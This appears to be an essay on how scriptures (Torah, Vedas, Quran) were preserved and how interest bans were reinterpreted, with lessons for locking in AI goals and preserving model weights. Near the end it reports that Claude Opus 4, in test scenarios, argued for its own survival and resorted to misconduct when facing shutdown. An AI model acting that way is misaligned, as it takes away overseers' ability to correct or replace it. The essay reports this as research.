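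*The Number of Variants in the Greek New Testament* stresses that the number of variants reflects how often scribes copied more than how badly they copied. Each of the roughly 5,000 manuscripts adds about a hundred new variants on average. If only one manuscript had survived, there would be no variants and no way to find its mistakes.

Scholars use the variants to work out earlier readings. Following the majority of manuscripts would be misleading, because many descend from the same faulty copy. Suppose a sentence is missing from four manuscripts and present in three. If the four also share several unusual mistakes, they probably have a common ancestor and count as one witness. Scholars also give more weight to old manuscripts and ask which reading a copyist would more likely have changed into the other. Most medieval manuscripts of John's Gospel include the story of a woman accused of adultery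 (John 7:53–8:11), but the earliest ones don't, and nearly all scholars conclude that someone added it later.

Scholars have much less to compare for the Torah than for the New Testament, whose scribes left a less uniform text but more evidence for correcting their mistakes. According to summaries of Tov's articles on *Prof. Emanuel Tov*, scholars could in theory reconstruct a Torah text from the third century BCE by comparing the Masoretic version with the Septuagint, the Samaritan Pentateuch and the Qumran fragments. Comparing copies is of little help for reconstructing anything earlier.

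### Choosing the reference copy

The Hebrew Bible is good evidence that people can keep a text of more than a million letters almost unchanged for nearly two thousand years, using only pens, rules and regular checks. This required a community that cared about individual letters through exile and persecution. The community was also scattered, so no single ruler or disaster could reach every scroll. Proposals for lock-in differ in that one power would control every copy.

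The scribes could only preserve the text as it stood when they began to copy it exactly, just as an error-correcting code would preserve the weights of a badly trained AI. If the AI's founders also kept earlier versions of the weights and records of the training, later inspectors could look for faults in the original, much as the Qumran scrolls revealed old insertions in Isaiah. But inspectors could use these materials to change the original as well as to correct it, so founders who wanted a permanent goal might prefer to delete them.

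## The Vedas and the Quran

The priests of ancient India passed on their sacred texts, the Vedas, by memorizing and reciting them, whereas Jewish scribes worked from written texts. An early rule barred pupils from reciting after eating meat, seeing a dead body or writing. Muslims have kept the Quran both in writing and by heart, and have used each to check the other.

### Reciting a line forwards and backwards

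The four Vedas are collections of hymns, chants, ritual formulas and spells in an early form of Sanskrit. The oldest, the Rigveda, has 1,028 hymns. *The Fidelity of Oral Tradition and the Origins of Science* (Staal, 1986) dates the hymns to about 1500 BCE, give or take a few centuries, and their collection into a fixed text to about 1200 BCE. The semi-nomads who composed them could not write, and later Indian scripts probably arrived not long before the third century BCE.

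Brahmins, members of the priestly class, start learning the Rigveda at seven or eight. A manual from perhaps the sixth century BCE describes a lesson in which the teacher recites a few words, one pupil repeats the first of them and the others repeat the rest. Learning the whole text takes a few years, or at least five if the pupil also learns special recitation patterns. Pupils learn only the sounds at this stage, and most never go further.

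The patterns start from a list of separate words. In Sanskrit, neighbouring words run together and alter each other's sounds, so *ehi* ("come") and *atra* ("here") become *ehyatra*. From about 1000 BCE, by Staal's dating, scholars undid these joins and made a version in which the reciter pauses after each word. Later reciters recombined the words in fixed orders. For a line of four words, the main ones are:

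| Pattern | Order of the words |
|---|---|
| Plain | 1 2 3 4 |
| Word by word | 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 |
| Krama ("step") | 1-2 / 2-3 / 3-4 |
| Jata ("braid") | 1-2-2-1-1-2 / 2-3-3-2-2-3 / 3-4-4-3-3-4 |
| Ghana ("dense") | 1-2-2-1-1-2-3-3-2-1-1-2-3 / 2-3-3-2-2-3-4-4-3-2-2-3-4 / 3-4-4-3-3-4 |

In ghana, the reciter says two words forwards and backwards, then three words forwards, backwards and forwards again, and repeats the pattern starting one word later. In a long line he says most words 13 times, compared with six times in jata and twice in krama.

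Krama is at least as old as the sixth century BCE, and the other patterns are later. *The Vikṛti Permutations of the Saṃhitā* lists eight patterns besides krama, including a "garland" that alternates between pairs of words from the two ends of a half-verse. Reciters in Maharashtra, India, have kept up only krama, jata and ghana. According to *Vedic Chanting*, the tradition holds that harder patterns earn more religious merit, which gives people a reason to do the extra work.

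### Which mistakes the patterns reveal

A reciter may slip once while reciting the four-word line in krama, or he may have learned the line wrongly and built the whole pattern from that version.

| Mistake | Plain recitation | Krama with one slip | Krama from a wrongly learned line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping word 3 (or, in a slip, the pair 2-3) | 1 2 4 | 1-2 / 3-4 | 1-2 / 2-4 |
| Swapping words 2 and 3 | 1 3 2 4 | 1-2 / 3-2 / 3-4 | 1-3 / 3-2 / 2-4 |
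| Replacing word 3 with X | 1 2 X 4 | 1-2 / 2-X / 3-4 | 1-2 / 2-X / X-4 |

In correct krama recitation, each pair of words begins with the word that ended the previous pair. A single slip breaks this chain, so the reciter or a listener can notice it without knowing the line. Plain recitation has no such chain, but the verses have a metre, so a missing word usually leaves a line too short.

The mistakes in the last column do not break the chain because the reciter built the pattern from a faulty line, just as a checksum computed from a corrupt record will match that record.

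In practice, forgetting a word completely is harder than the table suggests, because reciters also know the patterns as sequences of sounds. Jata and ghana join words in reverse order, creating sound sequences that never occur in the plain text. To forget word 3 completely, a reciter would have to forget every memorised join that contained it, and do so consistently.

All 13 repetitions come from one person's memory. If he has learned a vowel wrongly, he will probably say it wrongly all 13 times, so taking the majority version would preserve the mistake. Pupils learn in groups under a teacher, which matters because only someone else who knows the text can correct him.

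The patterns also don't stop a reciter from leaving out a whole verse, since they link words only within a verse. Brahmins protected the larger structure with a separate memorised list, which gives each hymn's first word, number of verses, poet, god and metre. The order of the hymns also helps. *The Development of the Vedic Canon and its Schools* (Witzel 1997) explains that in the oldest books, the hymns to each god run from longest to shortest. A hymn that breaks this order is probably a later addition, and scholars have used this rule to work out how the collection grew.

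### How far back the evidence goes

Michael Witzel, a Harvard Sanskritist, calls the Vedas "tape recordings" from the Vedic period, usually transmitted without the change of a single word. But there is no copy from that period to compare them with, nor any equivalent of the Dead Sea Scrolls. The earliest surviving Vedic manuscripts he knows of are from Nepal and date from about 1040 CE. The oldest dated Rigveda manuscript in one major Indian collection is from 1464, according to *Vedic Ritual as Medium*, which calls for "critical reflection" on how scholars study texts that went unwritten for so long.

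The evidence that the Rigveda was transmitted accurately is indirect, and the best of it is linguistic. In the nineteenth century, European scholars compared Sanskrit with Greek, Old Persian and other related languages to reconstruct their common ancestor. The Rigveda's grammar fitted the stage of the language they expected. The brahmins who recited it could not have faked this match, because they did not know the reconstructions, and some of them spoke languages such as Malayalam that are unrelated to Sanskrit.

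They had also kept the ancient accent, a rise in pitch on one syllable of a word, which later Indian languages lost. *Frits Staal on the sameness of Vedic recitation* (Allen, 2024) quotes Witzel's comparison of this accent with that of ancient Greek. The Vedic word for "father", *pitā́*, and the Greek *patḗr* both have the accent on the second syllable.

This shows that nobody modernised the Rigveda, but it can't show that every word is original. If an early reciter replaced one old word with another equally old one, the grammar would look just as archaic.

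Agreement between distant communities is better evidence about individual words. Witzel, in a passage from the quotation collection Quotewise, writes that the Rigveda has exactly the same wording in Kashmir, Kerala and Orissa, which lie at opposite ends of India. If two of these communities had separated 2,000 years ago and each had let through one wrong word every 30 years, their texts would now differ in about 130 places. Their agreement suggests that errors were much rarer, unless travelling brahmins kept correcting one community's text against another's.

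The communities also share a version that goes back to Shakalya, a scholar who lived several centuries after the Rigveda was first collected. Their agreement can't reveal changes from before his time. Witzel thinks there were some minor ones, which he blames on "some unknown, rather erratic individuals". For example, the metre shows that the poets said *pavāka* ("purifying"), but reciters everywhere say *pāvaka*, and the patterns have preserved this altered form ever since.

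### Why the Rigveda was different

Staal reports that quotations of the Rigveda in other works are always identical to the original, but Witzel finds "innumerable" corruptions and substitutions in the many Rigvedic verses reused in the other three Vedas. Priests who needed a verse for a ritual evidently did not always treat its wording as fixed, even though they belonged to the same culture of memorisation.

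The great Indian epics changed even more. A bard who performed the *Mahabharata* knew a summary of the story and a stock of finished verses, and made up the rest to suit his audience. A father or teacher, by contrast, taught the Vedas in strict and often secret isolation. Oral transmission was therefore reliable only where people decided that the exact words mattered and organised their teaching around preserving them.

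Reciters of the Vedas were sometimes more reliable than books. Staal says that the oral versions vary less than the manuscripts, which scribes wrote much later from recitation. When a scholar edited one Vedic text in 1968, he settled doubtful passages by asking a brahmin from Kerala to recite them.

Witzel finds more errors in Vedic texts that only small groups recited, because fewer people could correct the medieval manuscripts that editors now depend on.

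Most of the schools that once recited the Vedas seem to have died out. In about 150 BCE, the grammarian Patanjali counted 21 schools for the Rigveda, 101 for the Yajurveda, 1,000 for the Samaveda and nine for the Atharvaveda. Witzel considers some of these figures unrealistic, so nobody can calculate what share survived. He mentions lost versions of the Rigveda, one of which had more hymns than Shakalya's and ended with a different hymn. The lost schools also had teachers and patterns of recitation, but these could not keep a school going without pupils.

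### Writing and memory in the Quran

Muslims believe that Muhammad received the Quran from God over about 23 years, until his death in 632 CE. *The ʿUthmānic Codex* (Khatib and Khan, 2022) defends the traditional account, in which his followers preserved the Quran by memorising it, writing parts of it down and testifying to what they had heard from him. About twenty years after his death, soldiers from different provinces quarrelled over how to recite it. The third caliph, Uthman, had a committee prepare a standard text, sent copies to the main cities and ordered people to burn all other versions. Some of Muhammad's companions had their own versions, and one of them, Ibn Masud, reportedly objected.

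The standard text could not replace memory because early Arabic writing left out so much. Van Putten (2024) divides the text of the Quran into three layers: the bare letter shapes, the dots that distinguish letters with the same shape, and the vowel signs. Early copies consist mostly of bare shapes. In the middle of a word, one small upward stroke can stand for *b*, *t*, *th*, *n* or *y*, so people could read the page fluently only if they already roughly knew the text.

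Reciters and scribes therefore preserved different features of the text, and checked each other on the features both preserved. If a scribe skips a sentence, a listener who knows the passage will notice at once. A reciter is more likely to confuse two passages with similar wording, and can check the page to see which is right. However, early manuscripts were little help with vowels and undotted letters, and reciters could not hear which of two identical-sounding spellings a scribe had used.

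### Spellings that go back to one copy

Such spellings are good evidence of how the written text spread, because reciters can't hear them. For example, the first word of the Arabic for "the grace of God" can end in either of two letters. The word occurs 23 times in such phrases in the Quran, and the two spellings are about equally common. The linguist Marijn van Putten looked up these places in 14 early manuscripts. If scribes had chosen at random, eight manuscripts would all agree at any one place less than 1% of the time. But the manuscripts and the modern standard edition had the same spelling at all but two places. A single manuscript differed from the rest at one of these, and four manuscripts shared a spelling at the other that the modern edition has lost.

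He concluded that all these manuscripts descend from a single written copy and that scribes copied them from a page, because nobody taking dictation could have reproduced such choices. But many scribes freely added or omitted the letter for a long *a* in the middle of certain words, much as Hebrew scribes once did with vowel letters.

The copies that Uthman is supposed to have sent out also left traces. Medieval Muslim scholars listed small differences between the texts of Medina, Damascus, Kufa and Basra, such as whether a verse begins with "and". The historian Michael Cook found that these differences fit a family tree of the texts. For example, the Damascus text shares some unusual readings with Medina but none with Kufa or Basra. Medieval scholars did not know how to reconstruct family trees from shared variants, so they are unlikely to have invented a list that fits one so well.

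### The text underneath

In 1972, workers found a large store of old Quran manuscripts in Sanaa, Yemen. One of them is a palimpsest, a parchment that someone washed and wrote on again. Both the upper and lower texts are the Quran, but only the upper text follows the standard version. About 80 leaves survive, containing roughly half of the Quran, according to History of Information. Radiocarbon tests date the parchment to between 578 and 669 with 95% probability, although scribes could have written on it some time after it was made.

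Sadeghi and Goudarzi published an edition of the lower text in *Ṣan‘ā’ 1 and the Origins of the Qur’ān* (2012). Ultraviolet light helped make its faint traces readable. The lower text puts the chapters in a different order from Uthman's version and often adds, omits or replaces words. Medieval scholars recorded similar variants from the versions of Muhammad's companions, including Ibn Masud's, but the lower text has perhaps 25 times as many as they reported for Ibn Masud's. It is the only known manuscript of a version other than Uthman's.

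Behnam Sadeghi thinks the lower text and the standard text descend separately from what Muhammad recited, and that many of the differences arose when people wrote down what they had heard, relying partly on memory. If so, both versions are old, and comparing them with the reported companion versions can show which wording is earlier. He argues that where the versions differ, the standard text usually has the majority wording. Asma Hilali, who made a separate edition for the Institute of Ismaili Studies, thinks the lower text may have been a teaching exercise. If she is right, it may be better evidence of one pupil's lessons than of a rival version.

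The palimpsest supports part of the traditional account, since it shows that other versions existed and that one of them went out of use. But it can't show who decided to abandon the old text or whether anyone enforced Uthman's order.

### When the text became fixed

Some historians have doubted that Uthman had any role in fixing the Quran's text. In 1977 Patricia Crone and Michael Cook argued that there was no evidence that the Quran existed before the end of the seventh century, and John Wansbrough placed the fixed text two or three centuries after Muhammad. Manuscripts have since ruled out the latest of these dates. IDEO's *The oldest manuscripts of the Qurʾān* (2017) favors a date close to the middle of the seventh century, or even earlier. Manuscripts in the earliest style of script contain 83% of the Quran, according to a count by Sergio Noja Noseda cited in Islamic Awareness' *Concise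 List Of Arabic Manuscripts Of The Qur'ān*, from a site that defends Muslim belief.

A more moderate theory, still under debate, is that the text became final only in about 700, under the caliph Abd al-Malik and his governor al-Hajjaj. Paul Casanova, Alphonse Mingana and, more recently, Stephen Shoemaker have proposed versions of it. Sinai credits the historian Harald Motzki with tracing the stories about Uthman back to a scholar who died in 742, long before Mingana thought they arose. But Sinai agrees with Shoemaker that this doesn't refute the theory, because the stories could still have arisen around the time of al-Hajjaj.

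Several other facts are harder to fit with a date of 700. The radiocarbon ranges of some manuscripts of the standard text end decades before al-Hajjaj took office. Replacing every copy across an empire would have been a public event, and his many enemies should have mentioned it. Shia Muslims, who think Uthman wrongly took the place of Muhammad's cousin Ali, use the same text and could have adopted another. The traditional date seems more likely, but even its defenders admit that small corrections as late as 700 are hard to rule out.

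### Several correct readings

The standard text fixed the Quran's words but not exactly how to pronounce them. In the opening chapter, the same three letters can be read as *malik* ("king") or *mālik* ("master") of the Day of Judgement, and Muslims accept both.

In the tenth century Ibn Mujahid, a scholar in Baghdad, selected seven readings of the Quran that went back to respected teachers, and later scholars accepted three more. An acceptable reading had to fit the written letters, be good Arabic and come from a known line of teachers. In the 930s, the authorities in Baghdad put two reciters on trial over these principles and made both recant. Ibn Miqsam accepted any grammatical reading that fitted the letters, even if no teacher had passed it on. Ibn Shanabudh recited versions that teachers had passed on but that did not fit the letters.

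Reciters of the Quran sometimes followed the written text. One accepted reading, that of Hisham, has "Ibraham" instead of "Ibrahim" in certain places. Van Putten's *Hišām's ʾIbrāhām* discusses reports that early Syrian copies spelled the name in those places without the letter for the second *i*. Apparently someone read the old spelling literally and made that pronunciation part of the recitation. When one channel is used to check another, quirks of the first can also pass into the second.

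Most printed Qurans now follow an edition that scholars in Cairo published in 1924. It uses an accepted reading passed on by Hafs, an eighth-century teacher, although many Muslims in north-west Africa use another. The editors based the spelling mainly on medieval books about how the old copies were written. Their spelling is very close to that of the early manuscripts, and closer than that of Ottoman scribes, who had modernised many words. Some mistakes remain, including the one that van Putten found in "the grace of God".

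### A second record for an AI

Keeping two kinds of record is useful mainly because they seldom fail in the same way. One faulty update could damage every copy of an AI's weights. Its founders could also keep a different kind of record, such as their own answers to thousands of difficult questions, and compare these with the running AI's answers. A mismatch would show that either the weights or the written answers had changed. This would work only if different people looked after the two records, and only for the questions the founders had thought to answer.

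Neither the Vedas nor the Quran could have lasted in this form without institutions that people kept joining. Families had their sons spend years of childhood memorising the Rigveda, and Muslims in every generation have memorised the Quran and paid for schools to teach it. Muslim rulers could also suppress other versions of the Quran and punish people for reciting them. An institution that controlled all AI systems would have far more power to do this than any caliph, but if it chose the wrong version, it could also remove the evidence of its mistake more completely.

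Both communities were mainly preserving sounds and letters. Staal argues that nothing comparable protected the meaning of Vedic verses, which scholars disagreed about for centuries. One ancient ritualist, Kautsa, argued that the verses had no meaning at all. Reciting without understanding probably helped to keep the words exact, because a priest who doesn't know what a verse means has no reason to improve it. An AI's goal can't be protected this way, because the AI has to understand the goal to act on it.

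## The ban on lending at interest

The Torah that Jewish scribes copied so exactly forbids lending at interest. Christians kept the same verses in their Bibles, and the Quran has its own ban. Yet without any change to these texts, Jewish investors now earn a steady 4% a year from other Jews, Catholic parishes hold interest-bearing bonds, and Islamic banks sell cars on credit at prices that follow market interest rates.

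### The verses

The Torah bans lending at interest in three places. In the King James translation, Exodus 22:25 is about loans to "any of my people that is poor". Leviticus 25:35–37 is also about a brother who has become poor, and covers food as well as money. Deuteronomy 23:19–20 doesn't mention poverty. It bans lending "upon usury to thy brother" but allows it to a stranger. Readers can therefore interpret the law as protecting the poor or as covering every loan within the community, and can disagree about who counts as a brother.

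The Quran (2:275) responds to the claim that trade is just like *riba*, an Arabic word for "increase", by stating that God "has permitted trade and forbidden *riba*". The verse defines neither term. According to a well-known tradition, the caliph Umar said that Muhammad had died before explaining the verse.

### Hillel and the seventh year

Jewish teachers had an early precedent for changing how a law on debt worked. Deuteronomy 15 cancels debts every seventh year and warns lenders not to refuse the poor because that year is near. By the first century BCE, people were refusing to lend for that reason, according to the Mishnah, the earliest code of rabbinic law. The teacher Hillel introduced the prosbul, a document that transfers a lender's debts to a court. The cancellation did not apply to debts in public hands, so the lender could still get his money back, according to Madlik, a podcast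 on Jewish texts.

Later rabbis asked how Hillel could override a law of the Torah. The Talmud answers that in his day the cancellation of debts rested only on rabbinic authority, and also that courts can reassign property. Samuel, a third-century rabbi, called the prosbul an arrogance of judges and wanted to abolish it. Hillel's defence came from the chapter of Deuteronomy that tells people both to cancel debts and to keep lending. Once the two commands conflicted in practice, keeping one meant weakening the other.

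### A loan written as a partnership

Jewish law forbids interest on a loan but allows profit on an investment. The main difference is who bears the risk of loss. A borrower must repay the money whatever happens to it, while an investor still owns the money he hands to a manager, so he loses it if the venture fails.

The Talmud called this kind of investment an *iska*. If the investor and manager agreed to split the profits evenly, the rabbis treated half the money as a loan and half as a deposit that still belonged to the investor. *Debt, Equity, and the Tricky Case of the Iska* (Rosensweig, 2026) gives the example of a $1,000,000 investment that shrinks to $800,000. The investor takes back the $400,000 that remains of his deposit, and the manager must still repay the $500,000 loan, so each loses $100,000. *Investing for Profit* (Gamoran, 2001) notes that the Talmud restricted the iska to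 keep people from using it to get around the ban.

Medieval rabbis looked for ways to make the investor's money safer. In the fifteenth century, someone asked Israel Isserlin how to earn a fixed return with almost no risk. Isserlin worried that a clever answer would make the Torah look like "a mockery and a jest", but gave one anyway. The investor should formally accept nearly every kind of loss, except loss through the manager's gross negligence. The investor and manager should then agree to presume gross negligence unless the rabbi and the cantor, who would almost certainly know nothing about the business, testified otherwise.

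In the sixteenth century, Mendel Avigdors of Cracow wrote the first standard contract, the *heter iska* ("iska permit"). Critics soon found problems with it. According to *Contemporary Halakhic Problems*, the Vilna Gaon, an eighteenth-century scholar, was amazed that the main code of Jewish law allowed a borrower to trade first on the lender's behalf, because work done to obtain a loan is itself a form of interest.

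Later versions also secured the investor's profit. The manager owes a fixed sum, say 4% a year, unless he swears a solemn oath that he earned less, and pious Jews avoid swearing oaths, even true ones. The *Annotated Shtar Iska* (2022), published by the Beth Din of America, a rabbinical court, still explains the "interest" as profit from a venture.

Jews whom the authorities barred from owning land had turned to trade and needed capital. But around 1900 many borrowers were craftsmen or labourers with no business to invest in. Shalom Mordecai Schwadron accepted the contract for them, reasoning that a borrower could have invested the money, and pays the fixed sum to avoid swearing that he didn't. In the twentieth century Moshe Feinstein insisted on a real and profitable venture, because the document "is not an incantation or charm". An earlier rabbi, Joseph Saul Nathanson, had counted a teacher's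 loan as business if he would otherwise have had to leave teaching. All three men knew the same verses and accepted the same principle about risk.

Rosensweig describes a recent case in which the contract stayed fixed while finance changed. In January 2024 one man gave another $500,000 under both a promissory note and an iska. The manager put it in a brokerage account, which lost more than three-quarters of its value in seven months. The rabbinical court held that the iska governed, so the money was an investment and the investor would bear any losses the manager could prove. The manager offered the bank's statements and two bank employees to vouch for them, but the court said the contract required two qualified witnesses who had seen the losses happen. The trades were electronic and nobody had watched them, so the manager had to return the full sum plus 4% a year.

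Rabbis accept the iska contract only because the manager has a real chance of proving a loss or swearing to a low profit. When a manager bought a fishing boat, two neighbours could watch him buy it and see it sink, but Rosensweig finds it hard to see how anyone could now meet the same requirement for two witnesses. Rabbinical courts also rarely administer oaths now. Enforcing the old wording more strictly therefore makes the contract more like the loan at interest it was meant to avoid.

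The Cairo Geniza, a store of discarded documents from a medieval synagogue, includes agreements in which Jewish lenders charged interest despite the ban, though historians can't be sure whether the people who signed them misunderstood the law or ignored it. *Legal Prohibitions on Usury and the Documents of the Cairo Geniza* notes that the lawful iska also helped merchants find capital.

### From mortal sin to the bank deposit

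The Catholic Church taught from at least 1150 to 1550 that seeking any profit on a loan was a mortal sin (Noonan 1993, *Development in Moral Doctrine*). In 1179 a church council denied notorious usurers communion and Christian burial. In the thirteenth century Thomas Aquinas gave the best-known argument for the ban. He reasoned that money, like wine, is used up when someone uses it, so a lender who asks for the sum back and also charges for its use is charging twice for one thing.

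Theologians allowed exceptions for reasons outside the loan, which they called extrinsic titles. A lender could claim compensation if the loan had caused him a loss or, as many came to accept, deprived him of a profit he would otherwise have made. Some also defended the "triple contract", which was similar to the heter iska. An investor joined a partnership, paid his partner to insure him against loss, and sold the partner his uncertain profit for a smaller fixed one. Each contract was lawful on its own, but together they had the effect of a loan at interest.

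The Protestant reformer John Calvin, in his *Letter to Sachinus* of 1545, questioned the ban itself. He made several separate arguments:

- He thought people had misread Christ's words "Lend, hoping for nothing again". Christ was telling the rich to lend to the poor, and did not forbid charging the rich, just as telling them to feed beggars did not forbid inviting friends to dinner.
- He argued that one Hebrew word in the prophets meant fraud in general.
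- He called the law of Moses political, and said that Calvin's own society differed from ancient Israel, where people could easily deal with one another without interest.
- To the old objection that money doesn't beget money, he replied that houses don't either, yet landlords charge rent.

Calvin concluded that people should judge interest by fairness, not by any single passage, since deciding by words alone would "treat God like a child". But he feared that readers would take more freedom than he meant to give, and thought it very rare for a man to be both honest and a usurer. He made separate claims about the meaning of words, the facts and the authority of the text, so a reader could accept one without the others. Not all Protestants followed him. Reformed Books Online's *On Usury & Taking Interest* reproduces a survey from 1654 that names six authorities against all interest and six who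 allowed some.

Governments changed their laws at about the same time. The Habsburg Netherlands allowed interest of up to 12% on commercial loans in 1540, and England allowed up to 10% on all loans in 1545. The English Parliament banned interest again in 1552, then relented in 1571.

Pope Benedict XIV sent *Vix Pervenit*, a letter dated 1 November 1745, to Italy's bishops. It upheld the old rule that any gain from a loan itself was usury, even if the gain was small and the borrower was rich and meant to invest the money. Benedict accepted that grounds separate from the loan itself could justify an extra payment, and that people could earn money honestly through other kinds of contract. But he warned against assuming that such grounds always existed, and told lenders to check. A dispute about a particular contract had prompted the letter, but he declined to rule on it because documents were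 missing.

The year before, his friend Scipione Maffei had published a defence of interest. A few months after the letter, Maffei brought out a nearly identical second edition, with church approval, a dedication to the pope and the full text of *Vix Pervenit*.

In 1830 Rome told confessors to stop troubling people who lent at the legal rate. Vermeersch (1910), in the *Catholic Encyclopedia* article *Interest*, advised lenders to follow local custom, as they would with any price. The encyclopedia's article on usury, on New Advent, reported that the Holy See accepted interest in practice, even on church property, but had issued no doctrinal decree on the question. The church's 1917 law code allowed church administrators to invest at interest.

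The meaning of "usury" also changed. According to The Distributist Review's *Is Usury Still a Sin?*, the word now commonly means excessive interest, so a Catholic today can condemn usury in the same words as a medieval bishop and have a mortgage without seeing a contradiction.

### Buying and reselling at a mark-up

Islamic banks have mostly tried to comply with the Quranic verse by turning loans into sales, which it permits. In *murabaha*, a customer who wants a car asks the bank to buy it. The bank pays 20,000 and sells him the car for 22,000, due in a single payment a year later. Borrowing 20,000 for a year at 10% would cost him the same. Unlike a lender, though, the bank owns the car for a time and bears the loss if a fire destroys it before the resale. The price is also fixed at the sale, so the debt doesn't grow if the customer pays late.

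Medieval jurists knew murabaha as a sale in which a merchant disclosed his cost and added a profit. Islamic banks began to use it for finance in the 1970s. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists from Muslim countries, ruled in 1985 that bank interest is *riba*. In 1988 it accepted murabaha on condition that the bank really acquires the goods before selling them. In some deals the bank owns the goods for only moments.

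Critics regard the difference as too small to matter. Mahmoud El-Gamal, an economist, argues that many of these contracts reproduce interest and add the cost of extra paperwork. Ibn Taymiyya made a similar argument in the fourteenth century. He condemned buying goods on credit only to sell them at once for cash, because the buyer ends up with money now and a larger debt later, and has paid for two sales. Other jurists had accepted a sale in the proper form as valid, whatever the parties' purpose. Modern banks arranged such deals on a large scale until the Academy rejected the organised version in 2009.

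A few scholars instead question whether ordinary bank interest is *riba* at all. In 2002 the research academy of al-Azhar, Egypt's leading centre of Islamic learning, approved returns that a bank fixes in advance, treating the depositor as an investor. The disagreement is partly over what *riba* means and partly over how it applies to banks, which the first Muslims did not have. It is also about authority, because no single body can bind all Muslims and Islamic banks generally pay the scholars who approve their products. Customers who choose murabaha still care strongly about complying with the ban, even though murabaha often costs more than an ordinary loan.

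### Drift or faithful application

Noonan treats the history of Catholic teaching on usury as a real change of teaching. According to *Development or Reversal?* in First Things, his later work presents many such changes as reversals. In *Cue for Portia*, a Catholic writer regrets that modern Catholics no longer feel Aquinas's horror of usury, and writes that something "has been atrophied and has decayed". The economist Robin Hanson sees loose reinterpretation of texts in general as part of a long cultural drift. In *Can Systems Stop Culture Drift?* on Overcoming Bias, he argues that explicit rules and authoritative interpretations can slow drift, but that modern societies mostly don't want to be held to them.

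Defenders of continuity reply that the rule stayed the same while economic life changed. *Usury and Interest* describes later followers of Aquinas debating carefully how his teaching applied in new circumstances. On this view, the extrinsic titles were exceptions that once covered a few lenders and came to cover almost all of them. In a medieval village, few lenders gave up a profit by lending, because they had nowhere else to invest their money. Once anyone could buy government bonds, nearly every lender gave up some profit.

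This explains the change well up to 1745, since Benedict XIV himself allowed for such titles, but it is less convincing afterwards. He had told lenders to check in each case whether a title existed, and the later advice to follow the customary rate made checking unnecessary. Officials may have concluded that a title nearly always existed, or they may have stopped enforcing a rule that everyone was breaking, and their conduct is consistent with either explanation.

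The verses can't settle the matter because applying them depends on the reason for the ban, which people dispute. If the ban exists to protect the poor, a company may pay interest on its bonds, but a card issuer should not charge a poor family 25%. If it exists for Aquinas's reason, both are wrong unless the lender has a separate ground for charging interest. Modern Catholic countries allow both, but Calvin's appeal to protecting the poor justifies only the bond interest.

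### Asking the author

Finnveden and colleagues propose to address this kind of dispute by preserving a mind that later generations can question. A stored Hillel could explain whom he counted as a brother, whether he cared mainly about the poor, and whether Isserlin's two witnesses were a fair condition or a trick. He would have no stake in a bank's profits. He would be a much better source than a text on questions he had already thought about, or whose answers followed clearly from his views.

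Inflation would make the ban harder to apply. The Mishnah reports that Hillel told women not to lend a neighbour a loaf of bread without first fixing its price in money. If wheat became more expensive and the neighbour returned a loaf, the lender would get back more value than she gave, which was interest. His ruling treats money as the stable measure of value. If prices rise by 5% a year, someone who lends 100 and gets 100 back a year later can buy only about 95% of what he could before. If he gets 105 back, he can buy no more bread than before, although he has gained 5% in money.

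In this case Hillel's notion of getting back the same amount could mean two things. He might keep to money, because that was his rule, or decide that a price index now serves the purpose that money served for him. Either choice fits everything he had said. Finnveden and colleagues recognise the general problem that a goal depends on concepts whose meaning may shift as a mind learns more. A stored mind contains the habits of thought Hillel would use to form an answer, but the answer may not exist until someone explains inflation to him.

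The founder's answer could then depend on whether he hears first about pensioners whose savings became worthless or about lenders who grew rich on hardship. Finnveden and colleagues propose starting many copies of the original mind, giving each a different account of the situation and comparing their conclusions. If each copy independently had a 60% chance of choosing the price index, a majority of 101 copies would choose it about 98% of the time. The institution would get a consistent ruling, but it would have turned a slight tendency into a firm rule that the founder never held.

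They also suggest asking a less-informed copy whether a better-informed one has broken a rule that it never wanted broken. The answer would depend heavily on the description, as the heter iska shows. Told that an investor almost certainly gets his money back plus 4% a year, a copy of Hillel would probably call it interest. He might accept it if told that the investor owns the goods and bears any loss that witnesses can prove. Both descriptions are true. Finnveden and colleagues concede that a summary can easily make a good decision sound terrible, so they would require either a strict definition of a faithful summary or a very high bar for objecting. In a permanent institution, the working AIs would probably set that standard, and their own goals might have drifted.

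People would also have to consult the mind and obey its rulings. Catholics in 1745 had a living authority in the pope, but he left the disputed contract undecided while his friend reprinted the case for interest. Finnveden and colleagues assume that an institution made of loyal AIs would consult the mind and act on its rulings, which would remove much of this problem if the AIs stayed loyal.

For a founder who still feared a wrong answer, they describe a stricter course, in which the institution avoids unsettling questions and, if necessary, stops technological change altogether. For Hillel's law, that would mean keeping a form of money whose value he would recognise and forbidding bonds, inflation and electronic trading. The old ruling would stay clear, but most of modern finance would be lost.

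## AI systems: stored models and running agents

A trained AI model is a file of weights. Large models can have a trillion weights, which fill a terabyte at one byte each. The owner can protect the file like any other digital record, by computing a checksum, keeping copies at several sites and comparing them regularly.

An AI agent, a system that takes many steps on its own to carry out a task, keeps reading new material as it runs, and this material can change its behaviour even if its stored weights stay exactly the same.

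### Promises to keep old models

AI developers retire their models within a few years, so a model's weights last only if someone decides to keep them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it has released. The promise also covers models it later deploys for significant internal use, and it lasts at least as long as the company exists. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories.

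Anthropic's reasons for preserving models include research on past models, users who value a particular model, and the speculative possibility that models have preferences that matter morally. Another reason is that, in fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced being switched off, especially if its replacement would not share its values. It preferred ethical means but resorted to misconduct when the scenario left it no other option.

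A company's promise to preserve a stored model can't outlast the company, and a company with a 1% chance of closing each year has about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years.

Keeping a model available costs far more than storing it, because the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models offered. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, less than two years after releasing it. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users of its chat service can still talk to the model, and programmers can ask for access. The company has not promised to do this for every model.

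### What an old model needs besides its weights

Besides hardware and instructions for the calculations, running a language model requires a table that converts text into numbers and the software libraries that its program calls. A reader on the forum LessWrong, where *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* also appeared, suggested restarting old models from time to time. The reader thought an occasional run would take little computing power, but reinstalling the software might add to the cost.

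Regular restarts would reveal problems that stop a model from running, much as scrubbing reveals errors in stored data. The owner would discover that a software library was missing while someone still knew how to replace it. But a restarted model may not behave exactly as it did before. Different chips can round numbers differently or add them in a different order, so an old model on new hardware may occasionally choose a different word. To get exactly the same answers, the owner would also have to imitate the old arithmetic.

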